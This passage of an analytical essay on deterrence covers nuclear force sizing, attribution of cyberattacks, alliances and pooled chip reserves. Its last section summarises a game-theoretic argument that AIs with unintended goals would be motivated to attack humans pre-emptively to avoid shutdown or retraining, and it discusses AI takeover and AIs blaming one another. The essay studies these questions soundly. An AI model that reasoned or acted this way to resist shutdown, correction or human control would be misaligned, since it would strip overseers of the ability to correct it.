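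American analysts disagree about whether the expansion is necessary. Greg Weaver concludes in an Atlantic Council paper that the United States may need more than 1,550 deployed warheads to deter both rivals at once. The Bulwark's *Is the United States Ready for the Next Nuclear Era?* makes Krepinevich's argument that the country must be able to retaliate against one rival and still deter the other. Glaser, Acton and Fetter (2023) take the opposing view in *The U.S. Nuclear Arsenal Can Deter Both China and Russia*. They quote the national security adviser Jake Sullivan, who said in 2023 that American forces did not need to outnumber those of both competitors combined.

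Much of the disagreement is about targets. If American warheads are meant to destroy Chinese silos, each new silo requires about two more warheads. If they are meant for retaliation against cities and industry, a new silo matters only if it helps China destroy more American weapons. Acton argues in *Optimal Deterrence* that rivals' forces are too hard to destroy for counterforce to bring much benefit. If he is right, the United States needs a secure reserve for each rival, which is a much smaller requirement than the ability to disarm both.

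### Identifying the attacker

A state with several rivals also has to work out which of them attacked it. The condition for deterrence therefore needs another term:

p × q × w × D > G

Here q is the chance that the victim correctly identifies the attacker. As before, p stands for survival and reach, w for the will to retaliate, D for the damage and G for the attacker's gain.

Suppose p is 30% and both q and w are 50%. Multiplying them gives 7.5%, so the damage must be more than 13 times the attacker's gain to deter an attack. For a nuclear power with a 90% chance of survival, near certainty about who attacked and the same 50% chance of firing, the damage would only have to be about 2.2 times the gain.

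When there are many suspects, even good evidence may leave a 50% chance of blaming the wrong one. Suppose investigators find a piece of code that is nine times as likely to turn up if state X is guilty as if it is innocent. The probability that X is guilty is then 90% if there are two equally likely suspects, but only 50% if there are ten.

The risk of mistaken blame weakens deterrence further. Suppose X expects somebody else to attack anyway and thinks there is a 20% chance that the victim will blame X. If X attacks as well, its chance of being blamed rises by only 30 percentage points, to 50%. With p at 30% and w at 50%, its chance of punishment rises by only 4.5 points, so only damage more than 22 times the gain would deter it. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky show in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020) that aggression can spread this way, because when a victim becomes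 more suspicious of one rival, the others can attack more safely.

The table shows how long governments took to blame another state publicly for four cyberattacks.

| Target | Attack | Public accusation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures | November 2014 | United States accuses North Korea, December 2014 | less than 4 weeks |
| Ukrainian companies (the NotPetya malware) | June 2017 | Britain and the United States accuse Russia, February 2018 | nearly 8 months |
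| Winter Olympics in South Korea | February 2018 | Britain and the United States accuse Russian military intelligence, October 2020 | 20 months |
| Viasat satellite network | February 2022 | EU, Britain and the United States accuse Russia, May 2022 | 11 weeks |

Governments often identify an attacker before they say so publicly. American officials reportedly blamed Russia for the Olympics attack within weeks. But a government that wants to retaliate usually also has to persuade its allies, which can take longer than the investigation.

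The Olympics attack was also a false flag, an operation designed to make someone else look guilty. The hackers forged part of their malware to resemble the work of a North Korean group, and some analysts at first suspected North Korea or China. A victim that knows evidence can be forged may hesitate even when the evidence is genuine, so false flags can lower w as well as q.

An attacker may even want to start a war between its two rivals, which Cold War strategists called a catalytic war. Its gain would then include the damage the rivals did to each other, and could far exceed the value of the data centre it destroyed. Missiles are easier to trace, but radar that shows one came from a certain part of the Pacific cannot show whose submarine fired it.

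An innocent state has a strong interest in clearing its name. Rivals could agree beforehand to hand over computer logs and answer questions after a major attack. Complying would be difficult for a state that was innocent of the attack but had been spying on the same network.

### States, companies and users of open models

The nine nuclear-armed states can retaliate for an attack that threatens their survival even if they have little AI of their own. A few middle powers can threaten serious conventional damage. South Korea, for example, has built ballistic missiles to strike North Korea's leaders if the North uses nuclear weapons. One of these missiles, the Hyunmoo-5, reportedly carries a warhead of about eight tonnes. The missiles can reach Pyongyang, which is less than 200 kilometres from Seoul, but they could not reach most other possible attackers.

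Some middle powers could withhold supplies. South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML makes machines used to manufacture chips. But these governments do not decide alone. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines from China since 2019. It has already used much of its leverage over China, and it would struggle to use the rest if the United States objected.

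A large AI company may own more advanced chips than most governments, but it has no lawful way to use force. American law forbids breaking into someone else's computer, even in retaliation. Bills in Congress in 2017 and 2019 would have let victims hack back under certain conditions, but neither passed. Governments once licensed private ships to attack enemy trade, but the main European powers renounced the practice in 1856. They had good reason to, since a private attack can draw a country into war.

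A company therefore depends on a state to retaliate for it, and the state acts in its own interests. After the attack on Sony, the United States imposed sanctions on North Korea, and Sony had no say in whether they were enough. A company can withdraw its services, as Microsoft did when it suspended new sales in Russia in March 2022. This could hurt an attacker whose banks or factories relied on the company's AI. But the company's own government could forbid it, and the attacker could prepare by switching to another supplier.

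Users of openly released models are the hardest to disarm, because nobody can recall all the copies. But they are also the least able to deter an attack, because thousands of unconnected people cannot promise to retaliate together, or to stop if the attacker backs down. A state can organise some of them. In February 2022 Ukraine's digital minister called for volunteers to join an "IT Army", and about 300,000 people subscribed to its Telegram channel. The volunteers knocked Russian websites offline, mostly for short periods. Open models could affect deterrence more by increasing the number of possible culprits than through retaliation, since every attacker would be harder to identify.

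### Alliances and pooled reserves

A state that cannot retaliate by itself can ask a stronger one to do it. The United States has promised to defend its NATO allies, Japan and South Korea, with nuclear weapons if necessary, an arrangement called extended deterrence. Nobody has used nuclear weapons against a country with such a guarantee, and no nuclear-armed state has invaded one, although nobody knows how many attacks would have happened otherwise. In *Signaling Alliance Commitments* (2014), Fuhrmann and Sechser found that a defence pact with a nuclear power made a country less likely to become the target of a military dispute. Stationing nuclear weapons on the country's territory gave no detectable further protection.

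Allies have long worried about w, the chance that their protector would carry out the threat. In 1961 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, asked Kennedy whether the United States would give up New York for Paris, and France built its own nuclear force. South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing troops, and gave it up under American pressure.

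A third great nuclear power makes a promise to defend allies with nuclear weapons harder to believe. CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, points out that the United States now has to deter Russia, China and North Korea from attacking it or its allies. Krepinevich, in the Hudson Institute essay, fears that Germany, Japan and South Korea may become easier to coerce or seek their own nuclear weapons. It is hard to believe that a government would start a nuclear war over its own data centres, and much harder to believe that it would start one over an ally's. An alliance between AI powers would therefore need to promise a more proportionate response, such as joint trade bans or conventional strikes.

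Allies find it harder to share control of nuclear weapons than to promise to retaliate for one another. In the early 1960s Washington proposed a fleet of 25 ships carrying 200 Polaris missiles, with crews from several NATO countries. A trial with a mixed crew on an American destroyer worked well enough. But the United States wanted to keep a veto over firing, so the fleet would have left open de Gaulle's question of whether Washington would risk its own cities to defend Europe, and the plan collapsed.

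Allies could more easily pool the means of recovery. Suppose five states each set aside 2,000 chips and keep copies of one another's model weights. If an enemy destroyed one member's data centres, the other four could lend it 8,000 chips, enough to run about 25,000 instances. The chance of getting help would depend heavily on how the allies make decisions. If each has an independent 80% chance of agreeing to help, the victim gets some help 99.8% of the time when each can act alone, but only 41% of the time when all four must agree.

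The pool would deter mainly by reducing what the attacker gains. An attacker could prevent the loan only by fighting four more countries. Joint retaliation would still require the allies to agree on who was guilty. NATO first invoked its promise of mutual defence on 12 September 2001, on condition that the attack on the United States had come from abroad. It confirmed the decision three weeks later, after American officials had presented their evidence.

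### AI systems as parties to the conflict

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) apply the logic of first strikes to a conflict between humans and AI systems. They imagine AIs that have goals their owners did not intend and are strong enough to resist control but not sure of winning. Under current law, such an AI is property, and its owner has good reason to switch it off or retrain it. The AI therefore has an incentive to attack first, and humans who expect this have even more reason to switch it off.

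Salib and Goldstein give the outcomes these illustrative values:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each get 1,000 instead of 3,000. This is worse than the situation of Schelling's householder and burglar, who would each hold back if they trusted the other to. Salib and Goldstein also expect each side to try to disable the other permanently, for fear that a wounded opponent would recover and strike back. They concede that this is open to question if neither side could credibly threaten a devastating second strike.

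Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because it already expects humans to switch it off. A legal right not to be switched off would work only if the AI got more than 1,000 from obeying and humans kept more than 3,000, which is possible if they have 5,000 to divide but not if they have 3,999. The AI might also doubt that humans would keep honouring a right that cost them money.

Their remedy is to let such AIs make contracts, own property and sue. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. Courts could enforce small exchanges like this one, but they couldn't enforce a promise not to destroy humanity, because they might not exist after it was broken. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, both have more than 5,000 after 1,667 exchanges, which is more than either could gain by attacking.

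This calculation leaves out the chance that trade will end. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future gains would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed, but discounting can also cap the total gain. If each exchange has a probability e of being the last, the expected total is 3/e, which exceeds 5,000 only if e is below 0.06%. With one exchange a day, attacking would yield more once the risk of trade ending was more than about 20% a year. If each exchange were worth 30 instead of 3, trade would be better as long as e was below 0.6%.

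Even when peaceful trade is worth more, each side will attack if it is sure enough that the other is about to. Trade worth 10,000 remains the better choice until the chance of an attack reaches 83%, but if trade is worth only 5,100, the limit falls to 9%. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting AIs legal rights would reassure them about human intentions.

The argument also depends on a rough balance of power. In a podcast interview with Salib (*44*, 2025), Filan pointed out that a side certain of winning would have no such dilemma, and Salib agreed. Filan also asked whether reputation could replace contracts. Salib replied that reputation works best in small communities whose members deal with each other repeatedly, and that a complex economy needs courts.

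In an online discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a reader asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything. The reply was that the answer depends partly on whether humans can still produce something worth buying. An AI that is better than people at every task might still pay them for some work, because its own time is more valuable elsewhere. But if people need energy or land that the AI values more than their work, trade no longer gives it a reason to keep the peace.

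Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that giving AIs rights could make things worse if an AI used its wealth to become strong enough to win a war easily. The war would come later, and humans would be less likely to survive it. They would therefore restrict AIs' ability to improve or copy themselves and deny them broad privacy rights. They also suggest a "dead hand" that would cripple production of advanced AI chips if an AI tried to take over, which they compare to a nuclear second strike. The dead hand would deter an AI only if it could survive the AI's attack and the AI valued future chips more than what it could seize. It could also go off by accident, causing large losses for companies and their customers.

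Other writers favour different legal protections. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) suggests that a stable legal status may encourage advanced AIs to cooperate, and argues that humans could still take them offline temporarily. *Against Coercion* (2026) would give an AI inalienable ownership of its weights and the computing power it needs to exist, so that a violent takeover would be a poor way to gain security. Salib and Goldstein's objection to rights that only protect an AI also applies to this proposal, because humans would be giving up valuable chips and might later take them back.

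Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as one player, partly because millions of copies with the same goals might act together. *Against Coercion* instead predicts several distinct AIs in different countries, which could check one another. They could also form alliances, or blame one another for an attack, and humans would then have to work out which was responsible.
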